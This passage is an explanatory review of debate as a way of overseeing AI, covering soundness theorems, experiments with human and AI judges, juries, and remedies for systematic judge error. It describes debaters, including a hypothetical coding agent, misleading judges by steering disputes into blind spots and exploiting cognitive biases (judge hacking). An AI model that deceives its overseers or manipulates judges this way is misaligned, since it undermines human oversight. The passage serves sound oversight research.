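3. Bob works out ρ for her list. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the sub-claims fit together. Alice now has to defend what she said about it, and the players return to step 2.
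5. After d rounds, the human judges the sub-claim they have reached. Alice wins if the human agrees with her, and loses otherwise.

The number ρ is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument. Some sets of sub-claims would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that every such set has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight the sub-claims can have under this condition is ρ. Bob uses the weights that give this smallest total and picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

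Suppose Alice says the change to the mail program is safe because the server announces every deletion *and* at least two of three tests with sleeping laptops passed. She says all three passed. Her conclusion fails if the server claim is false or if any two of the tests failed. Bob gives the server claim a weight of 1 and each test a weight of 1/2, so ρ is 2.5. He therefore picks the server claim 40 per cent of the time and each test 20 per cent of the time. If Alice is lying about the server, he has a 40 per cent chance of picking that lie, and if she is lying about two tests, he has the same chance of picking one of them.

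The same reasoning covers every argument. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false entries would reverse it, so those entries have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ. Bob then picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Having picked a false entry, he faces a false claim again in the next round, with the same minimum chance. Over d rounds, the chance that Alice ends up defending a falsehood in front of the human is at least

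(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … = ρ^−d.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1 in 64. That is low for a single debate, but the engineer can run the game many times. An honest Alice who can answer all her sub-claims never loses, so a single loss proves that her answer is wrong. If she is lying, 191 debates will expose her with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and the engineer will have judged 191 small questions. If every claim splits into 99 others, checking the whole argument would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, questions.

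Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better. Suppose the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ in every round and never asks the human the same question twice. To be right with at least 95 per cent probability, whether the claim is true or false, Bob and the judge together must put at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions to the human. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is at least 58 questions. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument at once. However he spreads his questions, some set of errors that he is unlikely to ask about would reverse the conclusion.

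### One question or the average question

The two games protect the engineer in different ways.

| | Prover-estimator debate | The game of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the challenger expresses doubt | States probabilities | Rejects a fragile argument or checks at random |
| Who picks the next sub-claim | The defender | The challenger |
| Where soundness holds | On average over many questions | On each question |
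| The challenger's strategy | Depends on the defender's | The same against every defender |

A good average payoff can hide errors concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose 4% of a coding agent's changes affect sleeping laptops, and the agent is wrong about all of these but right about everything else. Its payoff in prover-estimator debate will be close to that of a perfectly honest defender. That may be acceptable for training, but not for the engineer, whose one change affects sleeping laptops. In the game of Li and colleagues, the minimum chance of catching a lie applies to her change too, so running enough debates about it will probably expose the error.

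Each player in their game also has a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the other player does. Alice's is to answer truthfully, and Bob's is to follow the rules for picking sub-claims.

Neither game requires the challenger to judge whether the defender's sub-claims are true. In Li and colleagues' game, Bob only needs to understand how they fit together. A challenger that concedes after a random check may therefore have no opinion about the claim, so its concession in any single debate is very weak evidence that the claim is true. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a false claim can survive one debate with probability 63/64. By the same Bayesian calculation as before, an engineer who starts at 50 per cent can be only 50.4 per cent confident after one win. After 191 wins in a row, she can be 95 per cent confident.

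### Claims and judges that the theorems leave out

Some true claims have no stable argument. A mathematical proof usually fails if any of its steps fails, so its sensitivity grows with its length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check formal proofs of the mathematical sub-claims and debate to settle the less exact ones.

The engineer's own question is also difficult, because "This change breaks nothing" is false if the change breaks a single thing. If the coding agent lists 1,000 features and says that each still works, ρ is at least 1,000, however strong the evidence for each feature. To keep ρ small, the agent would need a different argument, such as several independent lines of evidence that the whole change is safe, so that the conclusion survives if one of them is wrong. Similarly, for code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask the defender for enough tests to be convincing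 together, even if Bob doubts each one.

That works only if the evidence is independent. If the agent ran all its tests on laptops that were awake, the tests could all be misleading in the same way, and a majority vote among them would be worthless. The rules of prover-estimator debate don't check for independence, so somebody has to establish it by other means. A false claim of independence can make a bad argument look robust, so stability then affects more than the honest side's convenience.

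Both games also require an honest defender to be able to answer every sub-claim. This excludes an expert who is rightly confident in her claim but can't support it with steps she knows are correct. Barnes and Christiano were worried about this situation.

These theorems also treat human judgement as a reliable black box, and the lower bound depends on this. More powerful methods of checking would have to examine how that judgement is produced. Li and colleagues find this implausible, since it would amount to reading the code behind human judgement, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption about people would help.

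A black box that sometimes gives wrong answers causes trouble sooner. Suppose the engineer judges 99 per cent of the small questions correctly and her errors are independent. Over 191 debates, an honest defender has about an 85 per cent chance of losing at least once, so a single loss no longer proves that the defender lied. She could allow a few losses before rejecting a claim, but she would then need more debates to tell a liar from an unlucky honest defender.

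## Do people judge more accurately after a debate?

The theorems assume the human is a black box that answers small questions reliably. In a real debate, a person reads what both sides say and may pick the wrong one. To find out how often this happens, researchers stage debates on questions whose answers they already know. The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from debate.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

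*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions about long passages. People who knew a passage wrote one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole passage saw both arguments and chose an answer. They were no more accurate with the arguments than without them.

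A debate normally includes replies, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

A year later, Michael and colleagues got a different result with longer debates in which the judge could take part. Human debaters quoted verified passages from a science-fiction story hidden from the judge. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent after consultancy with a human expert. If the format made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 4 per cent of such experiments (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated the best achievable score at 92.5 per cent.

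The judges varied in skill. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. Judges were somewhat overconfident when they gave their answer a probability of at least 95 per cent, as they were right in 88 per cent of those cases.

When AI systems replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage. Judges scored 78 per cent after debates and 80 per cent after consultancy. Michael and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI consultants' lack of skill at arguing for wrong answers. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. The AI consultants were much less convincing, so adding an opponent could do little to help the judge.

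Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in 2024, again with hidden stories and verified quotations. People were right 88 per cent of the time when they had a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had only the question. When the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, without using the right answers, judges became more accurate. On these questions, extra skill at persuasion helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, but persuasion that exploits the judge's errors could help the dishonest debater more.

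### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people tend to have stronger views than on the plot of an obscure story. The researchers screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These people judged claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question either copy. In the consultancy condition, a single copy acted as the consultant.

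Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy, over 448 sessions of each. A later version of the paper adds human judges on claims about climate change, and reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics.

For COVID-19, the paper reports that debate had an advantage over consultancy of 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, though the second figure isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). These figures compare final scores after debate with final scores after consultancy. Debate itself raised both groups' scores by almost the same amount, from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent for mainstream judges and from 62.0 to 69.0 for sceptics. The advantages differ mainly because consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered mainstream judges' scores from 63.4 to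 55.9 per cent and raised sceptics' from 59.3 to 64.3.

The consultant's influence is clearer when sessions are split by whether it was right. From the published figures, judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 84 per cent when the consultant defended the right answer and fell from 61 to 37 per cent when it defended the wrong one. Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than sceptics. When the consultant argued against a correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.9 per cent for sceptics. Judges finished with the consultant's answer in about 60 per cent of the sessions in which it contradicted them, although the paper suggests that people often resist a consultant who disagrees with them.

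The researchers measured calibration (how well stated confidence matches accuracy) with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence in her answer and the outcome, which is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges were much better calibrated after debate, where they scored 0.231, than after consultancy, where they scored 0.335. But the debate score was only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying "50 per cent", and worse than the 0.21 they would have got by saying "70 per cent" after every debate.

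### Unfamiliar science

In a study that appeared in October 2026, Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They used ten questions on each of ten topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft.

The design controls for what people believe beforehand. A participant first chooses which of two general statements is true, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. Carro and colleagues call participants who choose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous". They kept the two groups roughly equal in size, dropping responses at random when necessary. The participant then chooses between two specific statements. One might be that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market, and the other that it funded exploratory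 research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. She states her confidence, reads a debate about the two specific statements, and answers again.

Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each made three statements of up to 100 words, and neither had hidden text to quote from. Each also had to argue in line with the general statement that matched its answer, so the debater defending the exploratory-research answer had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and its opponent could counter by citing Concorde.

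Among the 92 people in the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = .028). Among the 80 in the consultancy condition, it went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent (p = 1.0). These p-values come from a test that counts only people who changed their answer. After debate, 19 people switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 times in 1,000. The reported p-value is higher because the researchers adjusted it for the number of tests they ran.

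On a scale from 0 to 100, people's average confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9 after debate and from 57.4 to 73.4 after consultancy. The increase was larger after consultancy, even though consultancy had not made people more accurate on average.

The true gain is probably smaller than 16 points, for two reasons. The debate group happened to start well below 50 per cent, so it had more wrong answers to correct than the other groups did. Also, two of the other experiments put participants through the same procedure before testing group discussion, and accuracy rose less, from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in one and from 50.5 to 54.3 in the other. Neither gain is significant on its own after adjustment. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, or about 10 points. Of these participants, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, so the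 effect still seems to be real.

The comparison with consultancy is also less clear than the two headline results suggest. A significant gain in one group and no significant gain in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The final scores were 53 right out of 92 and 39 right out of 80, which don't differ significantly in a simple test (p is about 0.25). The formats also differed in that people questioned the consultant but only read the debate.

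### Where debate's advantage comes from

The counts below show separately how often people gave up a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one. They are calculated from the percentages published in the COVID-19 study and by Carro and colleagues, using the 92-person debate group for Carro and colleagues.

| Questions and format | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
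| COVID-19, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both studies, people corrected wrong answers at least as often after hearing a single consultant as after hearing a debate. They judged more accurately after a debate because far fewer of them gave up right answers. Someone who hears only a consultant has no way to tell a good correction from a bad one. In the science study, people who heard a consultant abandoned right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, while those who heard a debate were about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one.

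In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, both confident and unconfident judges switched from right answers to wrong ones less often after debate than after consultancy. Judges who began with a confidence below 40 changed 11.8 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones after debate, against 40.7 per cent after consultancy. For those who began above 70, the figures were 13.1 and 26.7 per cent. Debate and consultancy did not differ significantly in how often judges corrected wrong answers, at any level of confidence.

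For the engineer, a challenger is therefore most useful as protection against a coding agent that might mislead her. If she already wrongly suspects that a good change is broken, the studies provide no evidence that a debate would reassure her more often than the agent could alone.

### Does the benefit carry over to related questions?

If people learn about a topic from a debate, they should do better on other questions about it. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people, who answered one question, read a debate on it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first question and 58.4 per cent on the second.

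The researchers conclude that the benefit transfers to related questions, but the data don't support this. The final score isn't significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after adjustment), and its plausible range is 49 to 67 per cent. Their other reason is that people scored about as well on a related question as people in the main experiment did on the question debated. However, the plausible difference ranges from about 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so the researchers could easily have missed a large loss of accuracy. The questions before and after the debate were also different, so a change in score may also reflect their difficulty.

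### Juries

If each reader of a debate is right slightly more often than not, several readers voting together should be right more often than one. Carro and colleagues later sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and computed what each group would have decided. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent (p = .028 for both).

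The weighted figure is the highest score any group of people reached in the study. It represents 47 correct groups, only two more than under plain majority voting, so there is little evidence that weighting helps. The votes are also not separate evidence that debate works, because they come from the same people whose individual answers showed the gain.

Discussion showed no clear benefit over voting alone. In one experiment, people read a debate and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to speak. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be due to chance, and confidence rose by five points.

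### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave these debates to AI models. Without any instructions about what to believe, most of the models already knew most of the answers:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
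| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma, a small open model, fell to chance. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent (p = .041).

To imitate the design of the human study, the researchers then instructed models to hold either the right or the wrong general view. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's answers shifted further toward its assigned view. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the right view and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the wrong one, though neither change is significant. By contrast, the accuracy of people who began with the wrong general view rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent.

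Some models did correct themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent overall, and from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when it had the wrong view. It is hard to infer what the models believed from these results, because the instructions asked each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective for good reasons. A model that stuck to a wrong answer may just have been following the first instruction. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, AI judges that imitated particular people were 78.5 per cent accurate after debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges and 69.8 per cent for AI judges without such a role.

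Panels of AI judges mostly didn't help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy dropped from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent (p = .022). Without that requirement, judges in the minority still switched sides about three times as often as judges in the majority. Discussion improved accuracy only on panels that combined different models and gave them different personal backgrounds, where accuracy with seven judges rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent (p = .006).

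On the uniform three-judge panels, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for a judge who alone had the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones, which would count against the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But after they accounted for the judges' confidence, the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance (p = .22), and it was reversed on mixed panels.

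### What the gains depend on

Judges were most accurate, at 84 and 88 per cent, when the debaters could quote verified passages from a text the judges hadn't seen. Accuracy was 70 per cent when debaters cited sources on COVID-19, and 58 per cent when there was no shared text. These studies differ in too many other ways to compare directly, and Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate even with hidden passages. Still, the order makes sense, because a verified quotation gives the judge a fact she can rely on whichever side produced it. Without one, she has to weigh one debater's word against the other's. Carro and colleagues similarly propose that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when she has to give up something she believes.

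The judges in these debates also chose between two answers, one of which was right, and one debater always defended the right one. A judge could find it just by noticing that the other debater was struggling. The engineer can't count on either debater defending the right answer. Her coding agent and its challenger might spend the whole debate on sleeping laptops when the real fault is in shared mailboxes.

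The size of the gain depends on the comparison too. A consultant who is wrong half the time is a poor adviser, and the COVID-19 figures show roughly how much better one would have to be to match debate. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with a right consultant and 37 per cent with a wrong one. With a consultant who is right a share a of the time, they would therefore be right

84a + 37(1 − a) per cent of the time.

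This reaches debate's 70 per cent accuracy when a is about 0.7. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues' human consultants gives about 0.86. Both figures depend on people reacting to each argument as they did in the experiments, but people might trust a better adviser more.

Ordinary AI models are often more accurate on factual questions than people who have read a debate. On the science questions, GPT-4o answering alone was right 86 per cent of the time, while people who had read a debate between stronger models were right 58 per cent of the time. Asking GPT-4o would have been better for someone who only wanted the answers, but debate is meant for cases where a model might have an incentive to mislead and nobody can tell from its answer whether it has done so.

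### What a 57.6 per cent verdict is worth

Guessing between two options is right 50 per cent of the time. With 92 people, a score of 57.6 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 47 to 67 per cent, so that experiment alone doesn't show that people do better than guessing after reading a debate. The combined score of 58.6 per cent for 324 people does show this, because its range is about 53 to 64 per cent.

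Suppose the engineer were as accurate as these readers, with the same accuracy on good and bad changes, and initially thought a change had a 50 per cent chance of being safe. By the survival-rate calculation, a verdict of "safe" would raise that chance to only 58 per cent, so about 42 of every 100 changes she approved would be broken. With the 84 per cent accuracy of the hidden-story debates, 16 of every 100 would be broken. Neither error rate would justify releasing a mail program to millions of people without further checks.

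Using more judges could improve accuracy. If each judge is right 57.6 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 61 per cent of the time, close to what the three-person groups achieved. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 115 judges. But people who read the same debate tend to be misled by the same arguments. Those who began with the wrong general view were still wrong more often than right afterwards, so adding more judges like them would make a wrong majority verdict more likely.

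She could also act only on confident verdicts. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who read debates were right 75 per cent of the time when their confidence was at least 85, but only 27.6 per cent of their judgements met that threshold. With a filter like that, she would leave nearly three-quarters of the changes undecided and still be wrong about a quarter of the rest.

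## Can a debater win by exploiting the judge's errors?

Some of a judge's errors are random. If the engineer is tired and misreads one log entry in ten, a second look or a second reader will usually correct the mistake. Other errors are systematic. If she believes the log entry "sync complete" means that a laptop has reloaded its whole message list, when it only means that the laptop has contacted the server, she will misinterpret the entry every time she sees it, and so will colleagues who learned the system from the same manual.

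A debater can steer a dispute towards a systematic error in the judge's reasoning, though it can't plan around random errors. To win with a false claim about sleeping laptops, the coding agent only has to shift the argument to what "sync complete" shows. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, warns that debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots". Winning this way instead of by being right is called judge hacking, and debaters may learn it in training without anyone intending it.

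Most of the experiments with human judges weren't designed to look for debaters winning by exploiting the judge's errors. Michael and colleagues note that they didn't test debate against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

### Swaying verdicts about detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, set out to sway judges. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had two AI debaters accuse different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each debater described the scene, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal. The researchers told the debaters not to invent facts and showed the judges only the debate.

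The researchers then rewrote one debater's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases. They wrote two versions for each bias and each side, producing 64 manipulated debates in addition to the four originals. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit.

On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). This is half the effect of switching which debater used the manipulation, which changed a debater's share of the verdicts by about 17 points.

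| Manipulation | What changed | Shift in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Where in the argument information appeared | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | .105 |
| Verbosity | Longer speeches, with one more supporting reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | .052 |
| Fallacies | Bad reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | .201 |
| Jargon | Technical or legal language that added nothing | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | .201 |

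No single manipulation had a significant effect, even before the researchers adjusted for running four tests, and only about a fifth of the judges saw each one. The study is therefore evidence that manipulation works in general, but not that any particular kind, such as jargon, does. The result for verbosity is also hard to interpret, because an additional reason may reasonably persuade a judge.

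Liu and colleagues first tested every manipulated debate on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away, and rewrote it otherwise. Ordinary jargon or long-windedness may therefore have less effect than these selected examples did. This is less of a problem for oversight, because training a debater also keeps whatever sways the judge and can try far more variations.

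A more serious limitation is that the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged. An honest debater could not point out a false dilemma, for example, because its rebuttal answered the original argument. The study therefore measures the effect of manipulation only when nobody exposes it. Also, no debate had both sides using manipulation, as they probably would if training rewarded it. Tricks that help both sides equally might then cancel out, and the dangerous ones would be those that help a liar more than an honest debater.

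On average, the judges did little better than guessing. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second (p < .001). Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed for each story, so they were comparing two stories with two others, and the first two may have been easier to solve.

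Judges who are nearly guessing are easy to sway. Around the 50 per cent mark, a shift of 8.6 points multiplies the odds of a verdict by about 1.4. In the hidden-story debates between people, judges were right 84 per cent of the time. If only the liar used the manipulation and it changed the odds by the same factor, those judges would still be right 79 per cent of the time, and the share of false claims that survive would rise from 16 to 21 per cent.

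Noticing the manipulation may help judges resist it. After giving their verdicts, 30 per cent of the judges correctly identified the manipulated side. These judges had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges (p = .014). However, judges may have been more willing to call a side biased if they had already rejected it. Liu and colleagues also found that judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who relied on other things, such as motive. The researchers suggest having judges assess the evidence and logic on each side before they decide, but haven't tested this.

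### Checking an answer one already believes

The engineer may also be biased before the debate starts, because she knows that the coding agent has called the change safe and that the agent is usually right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people in this position. They gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probability. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, they gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of six questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

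The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent (p = .19). GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so anyone who had accepted all its answers without doing any research would have scored at least as well as the average participant.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after reading it, and even more confident after doing their own research. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. But their searches could easily have missed a mistake, since experts thought that only 39 per cent of the lines of research GPT-4 suggested for these questions were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. The research had some value, because people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

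An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to debate. In it, 192 people answered difficult questions after chatting with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and half of them also read an AI-written argument for each option. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69 per cent of the time, which is significantly lower (p = .003). Those who also read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from the model's score (p = .37). The arguments may have helped a little, but participants still did no better than if they had deferred to the model.

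Simple deference can also make oversight look better than it is. A 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI model beat both people and the model working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people were most accurate when they exchanged no messages with the model. They averaged 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But people could also have got these results by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else, a strategy that would not protect them against a model that misleads them.

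Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing oversight methods with "open consultancy", in which a single AI argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model as the adviser in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. They didn't test multi-turn debates, in which a challenger could supply the contrary evidence their participants failed to find. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, study free-form debate, which Barnes and Christiano's team had found unreliable.

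### What the theorems guarantee about a mistaken judge

Systematic errors limit what the theorems about debate guarantee, though the theorems remain true. At best, a debate reaches the verdict the engineer would have reached by checking everything herself. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, points out that when the engineer's errors are systematic, that verdict can be trusted only if the full check relies on questions that avoid those errors.

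Otherwise the rules can reward the engineer's mistake. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters have to predict the human's answers, so if the engineer misreads "sync complete", the prescribed strategy is to defend that misreading, and a debater that insists on the truth loses.

Li and colleagues' game relies on the human to reject any falsehood the defender ends up with. If every such falsehood is about "sync complete", the engineer accepts each one and never exposes the lie, however many debates she runs. An honest defender can also lose, because if the engineer always rejects some true statement, the defender loses whenever play reaches it.

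Irving gives an example of a systematic bias in judges. Many organisations plan to use methods like debate to oversee AI systems that do safety research, and people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. A debater defending such a scheme would be arguing for a conclusion its judges already hope is true.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

Irving's proposed remedy weakens the assumption that the human judge is reliable. It assumes only that she is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. The challenger, Bob, may choose a class of questions on which he distrusts her, covering at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever she answers one of these questions during the debate, he can replace her answer with any answer he likes.

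If ε is 2 per cent, for instance, Bob might choose all questions about log entries. The coding agent can then no longer rely on "sync complete" and needs another way to show that laptops reload, such as a test the engineer can watch.

This stops a liar from exploiting her errors. If she is wrong on no more than 2 per cent of questions, Bob can choose exactly those questions and supply the right answers, so the liar loses as it would before a judge who made no mistakes. But it also makes it harder for honest defenders to win, because Bob can instead choose questions she answers correctly and supply wrong answers. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win exactly when it has an argument that withstands every set of errors of the permitted size. As with stability, a true claim may fail if it depends on a single piece of evidence.

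The proposal has gaps, most of which Irving points out himself. It isn't clear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, and Bob then may not know where the judge's mistakes are. His class of questions is also too large to write down, so Irving would save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, who decides for each question whether to reject her answer. Testing Cliff on a sample of questions would show whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would need to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

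It is also unclear which questions the 2 per cent refers to. The engineer might be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions in her normal work, yet trained debaters could steer half of their disputes to the ones she gets wrong. A low error rate in her normal work would not prevent this. Measuring the rate only on the questions that trained debaters put to her avoids the problem, and the trainers can observe those questions. But she would then have to be right about nearly all of them, including any the debaters chose because she finds them confusing.

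The debaters also choose the wording. The judges in Liu and colleagues' study gave different verdicts on the same stories depending on how a debater presented its case. If each wording counts as a separate question, a debater can look for one that the judge gets wrong.

Wei Dai, replying to Irving's post, asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with the human's. Irving suggested two ways. The first is to have teams of experts spend much longer on some of the questions and see how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them. This requires knowing which questions to sample, and it would miss any mistake the experts share. The second is to raise ε until the AI can no longer make progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing". It shows how much error an honest defender can tolerate,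 but the real error rate could still be higher.

Dai also worried that few claims could survive such a challenger. His example was whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of questions about all programs, so Bob could reject every relevant answer and stay within his limit. Similarly, in the mail program example, questions about this one change make up far less than 2 per cent of everything an engineer might be asked. If Bob knew which change was under debate, he could overrule the engineer on all of them. Limiting him to 2 per cent of the questions about this change would prevent that, but the engineer's error rate would then have to be that low for this change in particular.

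### More than one judge

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes a partial remedy he calls debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate and pool their verdicts. He says this helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify biases they share.

The arithmetic goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose seven jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently. The majority is right if at least four jurors are. The chances of exactly four, five, six and seven right votes are 29, 26, 13 and 3 per cent, which add up to 71 per cent. If each juror is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 29 per cent of the time. Adding jurors widens this gap. With 25 jurors, the majority is right 85 per cent of the time if each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, and 15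 per cent if each is right 40 per cent of the time.

Independence alone is therefore not enough. Seven people who have never met can each be more likely wrong than right about "sync complete", because the entry is misleading. The engineer needs to know whether a typical juror is more likely right than wrong on the particular question where the dispute ends, and she can't infer that from a good average score.

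Suppose jurors are right 90 per cent of the time on most questions but only 40 per cent of the time on questions in a shared blind spot. The table shows what happens as debaters steer more disputes into that blind spot.

| Disputes that end in the blind spot | One juror is right | A majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 86% |
| 50% | 65% | 64% |
| 100% | 40% | 29% |

If a fifth of the disputes in a trial happened to end in the blind spot, the jury would look clearly better than a single juror. But the single juror would do better once debaters sent more than about 47 per cent of disputes there. Carro and colleagues found that three-person juries were more accurate, but their debaters hadn't trained against those jurors.

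Choosing jurors with different blind spots would help much more than adding jurors with similar ones. If only two of the seven misunderstand "sync complete" and the other five are right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time on that question. A debater would then need an argument that misleads people with different backgrounds. That is harder to find, but the manipulations in Liu and colleagues' study changed verdicts without being tailored to individual judges.

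UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, asks whether pooling judgements, weighting them by confidence or letting people discuss them first would reduce systematic error. Recchia and colleagues' findings are a reason for caution about weighting by confidence, which could give extra influence to the people who had worked hardest to check the claim and been misled.

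## When does a critic help a weaker AI judge?

Experiments on people are slow, so researchers who want to compare many formats often use a weaker AI model as the judge and stronger models as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Google DeepMind, 2024) tested six formats on nine sets of 128 questions, using about five million calls to AI models.

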